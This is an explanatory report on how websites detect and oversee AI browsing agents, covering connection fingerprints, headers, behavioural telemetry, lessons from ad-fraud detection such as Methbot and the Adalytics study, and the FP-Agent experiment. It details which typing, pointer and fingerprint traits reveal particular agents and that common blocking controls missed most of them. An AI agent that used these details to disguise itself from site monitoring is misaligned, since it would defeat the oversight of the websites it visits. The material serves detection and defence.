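# Detecting and overseeing AI agents from the websites they visit

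## What a website can observe when an AI agent visits

An AI browsing agent is software in which a language model operates a web browser to carry out a task for a user. If the user asks it to find and order running shoes, for example, the agent opens and reads pages, clicks, fills in forms and sometimes pays. *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)* (Packer, 2026) lists Meta's Muse, Claude Duet and OpenAI's Dots among the products that now do this.

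The company that runs an agent can record the user's instruction, the model's output and every page the agent opens. A shop the agent visits has only the data that reaches its own servers, and may have to use that data to decide whether to accept an order. Service-side monitoring is observation by the website or a company it hires. Agent-side controls are the limits, permission prompts, logs and stop mechanisms that the agent's developer or user runs. A website's ability to oversee agents by itself depends first on what its records contain.

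### One visit, layer by layer

When an agent visits an online shop, the shop's server receives a network (IP) address before any page loads. The shop can look up which company operates that network, and commercial reputation services report whether the address belongs to a datacentre or has a history of abuse. An agent running in its developer's cloud may connect from a datacentre, which few shoppers do, while an agent running on the user's laptop connects from the user's home.

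The browser then starts an encrypted connection by sending an unencrypted message, the Client Hello, which lists the encryption methods, protocol versions and optional extensions it supports. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) explains that the content and order of this list depend on the program's encryption library, so a download script and Chrome usually send different messages. A widely used tool, JA4, condenses the message into a short code, called a connection fingerprint, that a site can compare with those of known programs. The fingerprint identifies the software, so an agent that drives ordinary Chrome has the same fingerprint as Chrome.

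Every page request also carries headers, short lines of text that describe the browser and the request. The User-Agent header names the browser and operating system. Other headers give the preferred language, the previous page, any cookies from earlier visits, and whether a click triggered the request. The sender can write anything in these headers, so a contradiction between two of them often reveals more than either one alone. In August 2025, the developer Simon Willison published an example from ChatGPT agent in which the User-Agent header named Chrome on a Mac, while the platform header named Linux. Another header, Signature-Agent, named chatgpt.com. It is part of a scheme for signing requests, which lets an agent prove which service it comes from.

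The server normally logs the time, the visitor's address and the page or file for each request. For the shoe order, the log shows the search and its terms, the product page with a burst of images and scripts, the submitted form, and the checkout. This sequence of pages is the visitor's clickstream. The pauses between requests can also help identify an agent, because an agent often waits while its model works out the next step. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) uses the pauses, the request rate and the bursts as inputs to a detector. The log doesn't record what a visitor does between requests, so someone can spend two minutes reading reviews on the product page without adding anything to it.

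A page can include a script, a small program that runs in the visitor's browser and reports back to the site. The script can read the screen size, fonts, time zone, plugins and number of processor cores, which together form a browser fingerprint. It can also determine the browser's version another way and compare it with the User-Agent header, which exposes some visitors that misreport their browser.

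The same script can record behavioural telemetry, meaning the visitor's actions and their timing. Browsers report each action as an event. When a person types "shoes" into the search box, the browser produces five key presses, five releases and five "input" events, at uneven intervals. A program that pastes the word produces a paste event and no letter-by-letter typing. A program that writes the word straight into the field may leave only a "change" event, which signals that the field's value has changed. Pointer movements, clicks and scrolling also produce events. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) found all of these input styles among seven agents and used them to tell the agents from people.

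A website can collect a large amount of such data. The script that Kang and colleagues wrote samples the pointer's position as often as every 16 milliseconds. It holds events in the browser's memory and sends them when the visitor leaves the page, hides the tab or has generated more than 5,000 events. The researchers avoided constant reporting because the extra requests would distort the request timing they wanted to measure.

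A site receives these layers at different times. The address and handshake come before the first page, the headers come with the request for it, and typing data exists only once the visitor types. Kang and colleagues found connection and header data more useful over the first few requests, with behavioural data catching up as the visit went on. A site therefore cannot rely on behaviour to refuse an agent its first page. Many visits may also end before the richest evidence appears. *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees* (Southern, 2026) reports that most agent requests in one month of the firm's data went to product and search pages, not to checkout.

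Researchers use the term "client-side" inconsistently for logging scripts. Kang and colleagues say their system needs no "client-side instrumentation", although their test pages load a logging script into the visitor's browser. Wang and colleagues call a very similar script client-side. In both cases, the site writes the script, the visitor's browser runs it, and the records return to the site. Such a script is service-side monitoring for oversight purposes, because the site chooses the data and receives it. But because the script runs in the visitor's browser, the visitor's software can block it or feed it false events, and it has no access to the user's instruction, the model's reasoning or what the agent did on other websites.

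### Crawlers, fetchers, scripts and agents

Many other programs visit websites, and most are easier to recognise than AI agents. Training crawlers collect pages for building language models, search crawlers build an index, and fetchers retrieve a page when somebody asks a chatbot a question. OpenAI runs GPTBot, OAI-SearchBot and ChatGPT-User for these jobs, and publishes the User-Agent text and network addresses of each. Anthropic's equivalents are ClaudeBot, Claude-SearchBot and Claude-User. The *Bot reference* from Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, sorts such bots into the same three groups. A site can usually recognise them from a single line of its log.

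Site owners can use a text file called robots.txt to state which programs may fetch which pages. Compliance is voluntary. Anthropic says its bots follow the file, but OpenAI says the rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User, because a user started the request.

Anyone with a little programming skill can write a scripted bot. Tools such as cURL and Scrapy download the text of a page and run none of its scripts. For *Which Bots Show Up in Your Analytics?*, a developer writing as findutils sent ten automated visitors to a test page. Fifteen requests made with cURL or under the names of AI crawlers triggered no analytics script. Every visitor with a real browser triggered it, and two of those looked like a person. The test was tiny, but it shows why a site needs server logs as well as page scripts, which miss the simplest bots. Logs alone are not enough because they miss most of what happens inside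 a browser.

Other scripted bots use Selenium, Puppeteer or Playwright, which are tools for controlling a real browser. The programmer writes the steps in advance, and the bot tends to fail when the page shows an unexpected puzzle or pop-up.

Browsing agents often use the same tools, but the model chooses the steps as it goes. They load a page's scripts as a person's browser would, they can handle a new layout, and some can solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to separate people from programs. Some agents identify themselves. Google uses the name Google-Agent for agents that run on its machines and navigate and act at a user's request, and Anthropic lists its hosted browsers as Claude-Agent, separately from its crawlers.

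Agents on the user's own machine are the hardest to spot. Claude for Chrome, for example, is an extension that runs in the user's browser, so its IP address, handshake and most of its headers are the same as the user's. Fayolle and colleagues note that it can also inherit the user's cookies. To tell such an agent from the user, a website has to rely mainly on how it types, scrolls and clicks, and on any small traces the extension leaves in the browser. Hosted agents can also be harder to spot when their traffic goes through home internet connections, as Fayolle and colleagues observed with Browser Use and Skyvern, two agents with cloud versions.

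A user and a local agent can also both operate the site during a single visit. The user might log in, let the agent fill the basket and then complete the payment themselves. If a detector labels the whole visit as either human or agent, the label will be partly wrong.

### How agents read a page

An agent works in a loop. The model receives the current state of the page and picks an action, then the surrounding software, called the harness, carries out the action and returns the new state. Harnesses differ in how they present a page to the model, which affects the traces a website receives.

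Some harnesses send the model screenshots. This gives it roughly the information a person would have, and it outputs an action at a position on the screen. If the "add to basket" button is below the visible area, the agent has to scroll and take another screenshot.

Other harnesses send the page's Document Object Model (DOM), the browser's structured list of everything on the page. The list can include elements that are off the screen or invisible, so the model may pick a button before the page has scrolled. The harness can then act on that element directly. A related method uses the accessibility tree, the compact description of buttons, links and form fields that browsers prepare for screen readers. It keeps each element's function and label but drops most of the layout.

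Kang and colleagues designed test pages around these differences. On one page, a button appeared only when the pointer passed over a panel, so an agent working from screenshots could not see it at first. Of six agents, only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked the button. According to the researchers, AutoGen reads the accessibility tree and Browser Use reads page code, so both could have detected the button before it was visible. On a quiz page, the answer buttons had hidden labels that contradicted the visible text, to test which an agent would follow.

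Scrolling offers a similar clue. Wang and colleagues associate sudden jumps to an element with agents that can access the page's code, and a series of short scrolls with agents that view the page step by step. For closed-source commercial agents, this is an inference from the traces. Many agents also don't fit a single category. Browser Use showed both patterns, and Kang and colleagues describe AutoGen as also taking screenshots, with boxes drawn around the elements it can use. A scrolling pattern is better evidence of how the harness works than of which model it uses.

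### Four separate questions

A site owner may want to know whether a visitor is an AI agent, which agent it is, whom it acts for, and whether its actions are harmful. Behavioural detection mostly helps with the first two questions. If a visitor's pointer jumps between buttons and its text appears all at once, the site has reason to suspect a program, and a known combination of such behaviours may suggest which agent it is.

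A website may also be unable to tell whom an agent is acting for. Cloudflare's position paper *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), as summarised by Rijo (2026) in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, argues that a hosted agent stands between the user and the site and removes the information that a direct visit would have given. Thousands of customers may arrive through one company's machines, so a shop that tries to ban one fraudster risks banning all of them. Cloudflare now offers its customers a hashed user ID, a scrambled identifier that distinguishes between accounts behind a shared agent. Cloudflare sells tools for managing this traffic and has an interest in describing the problem as large, but the loss of information follows from how hosted agents connect.

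A login ties the visit to a customer account, but the site still cannot tell whether the account holder approved a particular purchase at that price.

Typing and scrolling do not reveal whether an agent's visit is harmful. Fayolle and colleagues give booking a train ticket as a legitimate use of an agent, and list ticket scalping and testing stolen passwords among the abuses. An agent that buys two tickets for a family and one that buys two for resale may produce identical events. The site learns more from the number of purchases, the payment history and later complaints. People abuse websites too, as Cloudflare's *Everything we launched during Agents Week* points out.

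### What a site can do about an agent

The mildest response is to log the visit and let it continue. The owner learns how many agents come and which pages they use. Cloudflare's *See the agents, set the terms* (2026) presents this visibility and control over access as separate features. A site can also limit how many requests it accepts per minute, which protects its servers without shutting anyone out.

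A challenge is a test the visitor must pass before going on. CAPTCHAs slow people down, and capable agents can solve some of them. Proof-of-work systems make the visitor's browser perform a calculation instead. This stops programs that cannot run scripts and makes mass downloading take more computation, but an agent with a full browser can do the calculation. For a purchase, the site might ask the account holder to confirm through a separate channel, such as a code sent to a phone. This checks directly whether the user approves, provided the agent cannot read the code.

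Some sites may prefer to send agents to a separate interface. Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* describes interfaces that let an agent book a table or renew a subscription by calling a function instead of clicking through pages built for people. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) adds the option of charging for access.

Blocking is the strongest response, and it can be selective. According to Rijo, Cloudflare's customers can block some agents only on pages with ads, or act against one abusive user without affecting the agent's other users. A site should choose its response according to how sure it is, because a mistaken log entry does almost no harm, but a mistaken block at checkout loses a sale and may shut out a customer who doesn't know why.

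### Measuring a detector

Researchers describe such mistakes with a few standard measures. A hypothetical site might have 1,000 visitors, of whom 100 are agents and 900 are people or other kinds of bots.

| | Flagged as agents | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other visitors | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of real agents that the detector flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged visitors that are agents, here 90 of 135, or about 67%. The false positive rate is the share of other visitors that the detector wrongly flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Those 45 mistakes are 5% of the 900 other visitors but a third of the 135 flags, so a product description can accurately state "5% false positives" even when a third of the flags are wrong.

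The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, or twice their product divided by their sum. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is 0.77 here. It stays low if either precision or recall is low, so a detector cannot score well by flagging everyone. Accuracy, the share of all visitors that the detector labels correctly, is easier to score well on. It is 94.5% in this example, and a detector that never flagged anyone would still reach 90%.

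When a detector also has to name the agent, researchers usually calculate these measures for each agent and average them. A good average can hide one agent that the detector nearly always gets wrong. Precision also depends on the share of traffic that comes from agents. That share is 10% in the table, but Packer counted only 0.2% on real sites, where precision would be much lower even if recall and the false positive rate stayed the same.

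## Advertising fraud: how bot detection has worked where payment depends on it

Advertisers pay for people to see their ads, so a program that loads an ad can distort the bill. The industry has tried to distinguish programs from people since at least the early 2000s, and it now has specialist detection firms, written standards and annual audits. Its record gives a rough idea of what websites can expect when they try to detect AI agents.

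### How a fake view earns money

When a reader opens a news page, the publisher often sells the ad space while the page loads. A supply-side platform, which sells space for publishers, sends out a bid request describing the page and the visitor. Demand-side platforms, which buy for advertisers, reply with bids, and the winning ad appears on the page. Advertisers commonly pay per thousand impressions (displays of the ad) or per click.

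A fraudster can set up a website, sell its ad space through these platforms and use programs to load its pages. At $10 per thousand impressions, a million fake views bring in $10,000 before the platforms take their share. The fraudster is paid even if nobody buys the advertised product, and an advertiser who loses a cent on each fake view may never notice.

The industry's term, invalid traffic, covers more than fraud. The Media Rating Council's *Invalid Traffic Detection and Filtration Standards Addendum* (2020) sets the rules for companies that want this US body to accredit their ad measurement. It defines invalid traffic as activity that should not count towards reported audiences, whatever the reason. The Council avoids the word "fraud" because it implies intent, which a measurement company often cannot establish. An advertiser should not pay for views by a crawler that archives web pages,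 for example, even though no fraud is involved.

### Checks before and after the ad appears

Detection firms such as DoubleVerify, Integral Ad Science (IAS) and HUMAN check traffic at two points. In the pre-bid check, before anyone buys the ad space, the firm either supplies a list of network addresses, browser names and device identifiers it has linked to bots, or answers a query about a single bid request. The buying or selling platform then decides what to do. The Media Rating Council's *MRC IVT Requirements and Processes for Pre-Bid* (2025) notes that a platform may check all, some or none of these identifiers against the list. The standard format for bid requests recommends, but does not require, including the visitor's network address and User-Agent.

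The second check comes after the ad has appeared. A script in the ad or on the page sends data to the detection firm, which now has more information and time. *2024 IVT Interim Updates* (Ivie, Oliveri and Pinelli, 2024) lists the patterns that accredited firms look for, including actions that come too fast or repeat too often, missing values, and contradictions between a browser's stated identity and its behavior. The firm then removes the invalid views from the count it reports to the advertiser.

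The Council requires firms to check for bots after serving an ad and discourages careless use of checks before serving it. If a bot gets no ad, its operator learns that something gave it away, and can change one feature at a time and send the bot back to see which version gets through. If the firm serves the ad and subtracts the view afterwards, the operator learns much less. A website that blocks suspected AI agents on the spot gives their developers the same kind of feedback as withholding an ad.

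### General and sophisticated invalid traffic

The Council's standards divide invalid traffic by how hard it is to detect. A company can catch general invalid traffic with lists and simple rules. This category includes crawlers that identify themselves, visits from datacentre addresses known to produce invalid traffic, and programs whose User-Agent header does not name a browser. Sophisticated invalid traffic takes further analysis to detect, often with several kinds of evidence and some human investigation. Examples are bots that pose as ordinary users, automated browsing on infected computers, and people paid to click.

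Every accredited measurement company must filter the general kind. The Council encourages them to filter the sophisticated kind too, and accredits that filtering separately. To keep companies' counts consistent, trade bodies maintain shared lists of known bots and datacentre addresses. When a company's investigation uncovers a new source that a simple rule can catch, the company is supposed to report it for inclusion, unless that would reveal too much about its methods. Traffic can therefore move from the sophisticated category to the general one even if its behaviour hasn't changed.

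By these definitions, an AI agent that announces itself is easy to classify, and one that runs in the user's own browser is hard to classify. Neither category shows whether a visit is harmful.

The standards also cover machines that produce both kinds of traffic. If malware runs on someone's laptop, the measurement company must exclude the malware's ad views and try to keep the owner's. A website faces much the same problem when a user and a local agent take turns during one visit, except that the user chose to run the agent.

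### Methbot

Methbot was the largest known ad-fraud operation of its time. Its operators, based in Russia, set up about 6,000 web domains with names resembling those of well-known publishers. On these domains they created 250,267 web addresses, each of which could hold only a video ad. By late 2016, their bots were playing up to 300 million video ads a day.

Botnets had traditionally run on infected home computers, but Methbot ran on servers in datacentres. Its operators disguised the servers' 571,904 IP addresses as home internet connections, and the bots imitated people by clicking and moving a simulated pointer. The operators had thus falsified both network and behavioural evidence years before language models were available to help them.

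White Ops, the detection firm now called HUMAN, began tracking the operation in 2015, saw it grow sharply the next year and exposed it in December 2016. It published the addresses so that other companies could block them. Some estimates put the operators' income at $3 million to $5 million a day, or between one and two cents for each of 300 million daily views. Others put it closer to half a million dollars a day. Outsiders could see the fake views but not the payments, which may explain much of the gap.

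In 2021, more than four years after the scheme was exposed, a US court convicted Aleksandr Zhukov, the Russian who led it, and sent him to prison. DoubleVerify (2025), whose chief technology officer testified, describes the case as one of the only successful convictions of a digital ad fraudster. Prosecution this rare and slow can punish a major offender, but the industry has to rely on filtering and withheld payments to control fraud day to day.

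### The Adalytics study

*On pre-bid bot detection and filtration*, published in March 2025 by Adalytics, a company that analyses ad campaigns, tested the industry on bots that were mostly much easier to recognise than Methbot. Adalytics obtained three collections of visits made entirely by bots, which together held more than a petabyte of data and covered over two million websites and more than seven years.

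One collection came from HTTP Archive, which records how websites are built. Its crawler runs in Google's cloud, identifies itself in the User-Agent header, and has been on the industry's shared list since 2013. Another came from an unnamed company whose crawler visits about seven million websites a month while posing as an ordinary browser. The last came from URLScan.io, a security service that opens suspicious links, usually without identifying itself, and records what happens. None of these bots was trying to earn ad money.

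The recordings included the code that web pages and ads sent to the bots. On some sites, that code contained the verdict of an IAS tool for publishers that marks each visit as valid or invalid. Since every visitor was a bot, every "valid" verdict was a mistake. The tool marked 17% of page views by declared bots, which identify themselves as bots, as human, and 77% of those by undeclared bots. Its recall was therefore 83% for declared bots and 23% for undeclared ones. It sometimes gave both verdicts for the same page view.

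Adalytics also found ads from thousands of brands in the recordings. In June 2023, URLScan.io's bot received a US Navy recruiting ad whose code referred to a charge for DoubleVerify's bot avoidance service. PPC Land reported that Laura Edelson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University who reviewed the findings, compared detecting these bots to spotting a sock puppet that carries a sign saying it is one.

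The comparison fits HTTP Archive's crawler better than URLScan.io's, and DoubleVerify's reply centred on this difference. More than 90% of the report's published examples involved URLScan.io, whose chief executive confirmed that it does not identify itself. DoubleVerify reviewed all 115 examples and found no trace of its own measurement in 62 of them. It says it correctly detected every impression for which it still held full data. It also says it removes general invalid traffic from billable counts after the ad appears, so an ad shown to a bot was not necessarily paid for. AdExchanger reported that IAS also disputed the findings.

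The Media Rating Council largely took the firms' side. It argued that readers of the report might take every ad shown to a bot as a failure of detection, although the buying and selling platforms decide whether to show an ad. It noted that Adalytics acknowledges in its caveats that a platform may ignore a correct warning. But the Council had not tested each of the examples, and it confirmed that it had never audited the IAS tool behind the 17% and 77% figures. It had not audited IAS's pre-bid detection either, though the company planned to submit it later that year.

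These replies weaken the claim that advertisers paid for all the bot views, but they do less to defend the pre-bid products. Buyers told AdExchanger that the price of each ad includes pre-bid filtering, which advertisers pay for whether or not the ad itself is later refunded. Adalytics says that invoices it saw suggested advertisers had been billed for views by declared bots. DoubleVerify denies this, and the Council says it has no insight into billing, so its audits can't show who paid.

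Adalytics found publishers that consistently showed no ads to HTTP Archive's bot, so filtering at least the declared bots was feasible. Many of the failures probably occurred in the handover between companies, since some bots received ads even after the IAS tool had flagged them. A shop that runs its own agent detector avoids most of this problem because it both judges whether a visitor is an agent and controls the response.

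### Why the true error rates are unknown

Adalytics knew that all its visitors were bots, so it could calculate recall but not a false positive rate. A tool that flagged every visitor would have had 100% recall. To measure false positives, researchers need visitors they know are people. To estimate precision on real traffic, they also need to know how common bots are.

Nobody has those labels for ordinary traffic. A detection firm might flag 100,000 out of a million ad views as bots. If 80% of the flags are right and the firm catches 80% of bots, there were 100,000 bot views. If all the flags are right but the firm catches only 23% of bots, there were about 435,000. The firm would report 10% bot traffic in both cases. DoubleVerify states that less than 0.3% of impressions involve general invalid traffic that escapes pre-bid filters. That figure has the same weakness, because it includes only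 the invalid traffic that DoubleVerify itself later recognised.

Later events provide some evidence of whether a click was valid. An account that clicks a thousand ads and never buys anything is suspicious, but a person could behave the same way. Microsoft Advertising's *General and sophisticated invalid traffic filtration methodology* acknowledges that the company is unlikely to catch all invalid clicks, because identity and intent cannot always be known. The Media Rating Council's *MRC Guidance on Existing Standards for AI Use in Media Measurement* (July 2026) advises ad buyers to ask detection firms what "truth" their models were built on.

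Browsers and privacy laws increasingly withhold details such as the full IP address. Under the Council's rule, described by Ivie and colleagues, firms must report a view as "unknown" when they lack the information to judge it. They must also publish a decision rate, the share of views for which they had enough information to decide. This prevents a firm from improving its apparent accuracy by counting every unclear visitor as a person. A bot can still hide among privacy-conscious users by withholding the same details, so Ivie and colleagues ask firms that look for sophisticated traffic to try to tell the two apart.

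The Council generally treats errors as material once they reach 5% of reported activity, a rule that would also work poorly for AI agents. Agents made up only 0.2% of the visitors that Packer counted, so a detector could miss them all and its errors would still be far below 5%.

### What carries over to AI agents

Combining several kinds of evidence carries over well to detecting AI agents. Methbot could fake pointer movements and disguise its addresses, but it still had to keep hundreds of thousands of invented visitors consistent with one another. Websites can cross-check agents that run in a developer's cloud in similar ways. They have less to cross-check when an agent runs in the user's own browser, because most of its details are the user's own.

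Pooling data across websites also helps detect bots. A detection firm with scripts on thousands of sites can notice that one device is playing videos on hundreds of them at once, even if its activity on each site looks ordinary. The same method could reveal an agent's habits from many short visits. But it would also give the firm a record of where people shop and what they read, and as agent use spreads among ordinary customers, more of that record would concern people who have done nothing wrong.

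Audits give buyers some protection against exaggerated claims. Every year, independent accountants inspect an accredited firm's code and test its systems, with access that an outside researcher like Adalytics does not have. But an audit covers only the products a firm submits, and the organisation that sets the auditors' rules includes the audited companies among its members. PPC Land reported that Check My Ads, a watchdog that worked with Adalytics on the bot study, raised this objection in 2025 to the Council's proposed rules for ad auctions. Participation can also lapse. *Old locks, new thieves. It's time to retire the verification rubber stamp* (Dhalluin, 2026) notes that Google and The Trade Desk, a large ad-buying platform, have stepped back from a separate anti-fraud certification.

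Advertising's greatest advantage is that payments can be refunded. If a view is wrongly counted, the parties can correct the accounts weeks later. A shop can sometimes do something similar by holding a suspicious order before dispatch, but it cannot take back a page that an agent has copied or recover a sale lost by turning away a real customer.

Even in advertising, the corrections can be harsh. MonetizeMore, a company that sells traffic filtering, has warned publishers that invalid traffic can cost them all their unpaid Google ad revenue (Rijo, 2026, *Invalid traffic can wipe out unpaid Google ad revenue, MonetizeMore warns*). The Council's standards require a way for publishers to challenge such decisions, but this requirement does not extend to individual browsers or addresses. A customer whose agent cannot check out needs a way to appeal, unlike an ad-fraud bot.

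### When the bot is a customer's delegate

The most serious flaw in the analogy with ad fraud is that identifying an AI agent doesn't settle how a website should treat it. An ad-measurement firm can leave a view out of its count once it knows the visitor is a program, but a shop still has to decide whether it wants an agent's visit, since the agent may be there to spend a customer's money.

Ad firms have so far put agents into existing categories of invalid traffic. HUMAN classifies declared agents, along with crawlers, as general invalid traffic and undeclared agents as sophisticated invalid traffic (Azad and Waters, 2026, *Seeing Beyond the Headlines*). Azad and Waters stress that automation is not the same as fraud and that agents are not currently a main source of ad abuse. An opinion piece in AdExchanger argues that the industry needs a new term for trusted agents that act for real people.

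For billing, though, the old label may often be right. An agent that reads a page's code to find running shoes may load a banner ad that no person sees, and the advertiser has good reason not to pay for it. Amazon has complained in its lawsuit against Perplexity about having to separate such traffic from the views it bills for. But a visit that is invalid as an ad view can still lead to a valid purchase, so a shop that blocks visitors based on an ad firm's verdict could turn away its own buyers.

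Ad exposure is harder to classify when a user watches the screen while an agent browses, or when the agent reads an ad and recommends the product. The Council's 2026 guidance lists exposure through "human-involved" agents among its unsettled grey areas. *Media Rating Council sets Q1 2027 draft for first AI measurement standards* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Council plans to release the first part of its draft AI standards for public comment in early 2027 and the second part by the middle of that year. Invalid traffic is a listed topic, but the announcement does not specify which draft will cover it.

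## The FP-Agent experiment: telling seven agents from people by typing, scrolling and clicking

Ad-fraud firms seldom know which visitors to an ordinary website are people, so they cannot measure their own error rates. Researchers can avoid this problem by sending all the visitors themselves. Wang and colleagues did this for FP-Agent, a detector they described in May 2026 and trained on recorded visits by seven AI agents and 56 students. The detector distinguished the agents from the students almost perfectly on tasks it had already seen, but it did much worse on an unfamiliar task when it could use only behavioural data.

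### How the experiment worked

The researchers built a honeypot, a website for recording the visits of known programs or people. Agents and students used separate copies of it, each at an address containing ten random characters. The server returned an error for any other address, which kept out stray crawlers, so the researchers knew whose visit each recording captured.

Two of the agents, ChatGPT Agent and Meta's Manus, ran in their developers' clouds. The other five ran on the researchers' computers: OpenAI's Atlas browser, Perplexity's Comet browser, the Claude for Chrome extension, and the open-source agents Browser Use and Skyvern. The researchers left out Google's Project Mariner, then in beta, because it could not complete the tasks.

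Visitors had three tasks. They booked a flight from San Francisco to New York through a long form with text boxes, menus and a date picker. They searched a shop for keyboards, filtered the results by price and put the first three in the basket. They read a forum thread about chatbots and posted a summary. Each agent made 1,000 visits, divided equally among the tasks, and usually finished within three minutes. The students did each task three times on their own computers. That should have produced 504 sessions, but Wang and colleagues report 546 and do not explain the difference.

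A script on the pages recorded every visit. From the recordings, the researchers calculated 418 features of the browser, such as its fonts and screen size, and 50 features of behaviour, such as the average time between key presses. They then used 80% of the visits to train a classifier with XGBoost, a method that builds a long series of decision trees. Each tree sorts visits by a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the visitor pasted any text, and each new tree corrects some of the earlier trees' errors. The researchers tested the classifier on the other 20%, or about 1,500 visits, of which roughly 110 were human. It had to label each visit as human or as one of the seven agents.

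### Typing

The students' average gap between one key and the next was about 120 milliseconds. No agent came close.

| Visitor | How it entered text | Mean gap between keys (ms) | Mean time a key stayed down (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Key presses | 120.43 | 97.48 |
| Skyvern | Key presses, with direct insertion for most of a long text | 9.52 | 11.33 |
| Browser Use | Key presses | 5.31 | 10.19 |
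| Manus | Key presses | 1.39 | 52.92 |
| Claude for Chrome | Direct insertion, or key presses when told to type | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| ChatGPT Agent | Pasting with Ctrl+V | none | 66.58 |
| Comet | Pasting by program | none | 2.97 (a shortcut used on Windows) |
| Atlas | Pasting by program | none | none |

The students also typed far less regularly. The gaps between their keystrokes had a standard deviation of 79 milliseconds, against less than 1 millisecond for every agent that typed. An agent slowed to human speed would therefore still stand out if its rhythm stayed even. People also often press the next key before releasing the last one. FP-Agent's features do not directly record this overlap, but a later detector could.

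Some agents had habits that a site could recognise from a single form. ChatGPT Agent sometimes reported that it was running on a Mac but pasted with Ctrl+V, although the Mac shortcut is Cmd+V. Skyvern inserts all but the last 20 characters of a long text at once, then types the rest with a 10-millisecond pause between keys. The researchers found this rule in Skyvern's published code, and it matched their recordings.

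Browser Use's recorded timings matched its code less closely. The code sets a pause of 18 milliseconds between keys and holds each key for 1 millisecond, but the page recorded pauses of about 5 milliseconds and holds of about 10. Wang and colleagues think the browser delayed some events while it was drawing the page, then processed several in a burst. If so, the same agent could have a somewhat different typing rhythm on a slower computer.

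A user's instructions can also change the traces. Claude for Chrome normally inserts text directly into a field. In the forum task, the researchers told every agent to type its reply rather than paste it. Only Claude switched from direct insertion to key presses, which were less than a millisecond apart.

Corrections were a poor sign of a human typist. Delete keys made up 7% of Manus's key presses and 2% of Skyvern's, similar to the students' rates. Manus pressed delete before filling a field. Skyvern repeatedly typed some text, deleted it and typed another version with the same meaning, perhaps because its model had produced several versions.

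### Scrolling and pointer movement

Agents scrolled in separate jumps. Skyvern, Manus and Browser Use often jumped to the same few positions in zero milliseconds. The students scrolled smoothly, and for longer and farther than most of the agents. But ChatGPT Agent scrolled even longer and farther on average than the students, so a site could not pick out agents just by how much they scroll.

Pointer movement separated the agents from people more consistently. When a person clicks "add to basket", the pointer travels across the page and the browser reports a stream of positions. All seven agents produced only one movement event, at the button itself, followed immediately by the press and release of the mouse button.

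The classifier had data on the direction and curvature of the students' pointer paths, but the agents had no paths to measure. The range of curvature was the second most important feature in the classifier that used all the data, behind the presence of a paste event. Kang and colleagues, who tested a partly different set of agents, also found that pointer and keyboard data could separate agents with similar connection fingerprints.

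### How well the classifier did

Wang and colleagues trained separate classifiers on the browser features, the behavioural features and both together. They scored each classifier by F1, which combines precision and recall. They then repeated the test with one task left out of the training data.

| Test | F1, browser only | F1, behaviour only | F1, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three tasks in training | 0.82 | 0.9994 | 1.00 |
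| Forum task left out | not tested | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Flight task left out | not tested | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Shopping task left out | not tested | 0.74 | 0.97 |

When training included all the tasks, the F1 of 0.9994 corresponded to about one mistake in the 1,500 test visits. The browser features did worse because Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome all produced the same fingerprint on the researchers' Mac. Atlas ran only on that Mac, so it supplied the most training examples with that fingerprint, and the classifier labelled the other two agents' Mac visits as Atlas.

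For most of the local agents, the fingerprint reflected the researchers' computer more than the agent. The cloud agents' fingerprints revealed more about the agents themselves. ChatGPT Agent always reported 13 processor cores and a single font, Calibri, even when it reported a different operating system. Manus consistently reported six cores, 4 GB of memory and no fonts. Other websites could look for these combinations, at least until the developers change their servers.

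### Why an unfamiliar task was harder

A visitor's behaviour depends on the task. The number of times a field changes, for example, depends largely on how many fields there are, so a classifier trained on a search box and a forum reply has little basis for judging the count from a long flight form. Claude for Chrome pressed keys to enter text only in the forum task, so a classifier trained only on the flight and shopping tasks would have wrongly learned to treat typing as a sign that a visitor was not Claude.

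Browser features don't change with the task. Manus reports six cores whether it is booking a flight or buying a keyboard, and this kept the combined score above 0.93. But the five local agents ran on the same few computers in training and in testing. A real shop would have visits from Claude for Chrome on thousands of customers' laptops, nearly all of them new to the classifier, and each laptop would have the same fingerprint when its owner shopped without the agent. No student in the experiment shared a fingerprint with an agent, but Wang and colleagues caution that such overlap may well occur in practice. The combined scores on unfamiliar tasks are therefore probably too high for agents that run on the user's own machine.

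The low F1 scores for behaviour alone may understate how well it separates agents from people. F1 counts confusing Claude with Atlas as heavily as confusing Claude with a student, and the published results do not separate these mistakes. None of the agents moved the pointer continuously in any task, so a shop that only wanted to know whether a visitor was a person might do better than 0.63 suggests.

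The browser features are more stable than the behavioural ones, but they also pose a greater privacy risk because they can help a site recognise a returning customer who has deleted their cookies. The 56 students produced 57 different browser fingerprints, although the most common one covered an eighth of their sessions. The 50 behavioural features record timings, counts and movements, but not the text a visitor types. The researchers scrambled the students' IP addresses and kept the list of participants separate from the recordings. A shop that collected the same features could link them to names and orders.

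### How long the site has to watch

A website cannot wait for the full recording if it is to respond during a visit, so Wang and colleagues tested FP-Agent on the first 5 seconds of behaviour, then the first 10, and so on up to 180. The F1 score kept rising for about three minutes with behaviour alone, but levelled off after about one minute with browser features added. Browser features alone gave the same score throughout, because a page can read them as soon as it loads.

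Three minutes is about as long as most agents needed for an entire task, so a shop that relied only on behaviour might not reach its most reliable verdict until after the agent had placed the order. The researchers also measured time from the visitor's first recorded action, so any time the agent spent reading the page beforehand adds to the delay. A shop would have to accept a less reliable verdict to act before checkout.

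### The comparison with Cloudflare

Wang and colleagues also tested a defence that many websites already have. They turned on two free Cloudflare controls on their site and had each agent attempt the tasks. AI Crawl Control lets a site owner block particular AI crawlers and assistants, while Block AI Bots is a single switch against AI crawlers in general. FP-Agent recognised all seven agents, but Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, and the other six completed their tasks.

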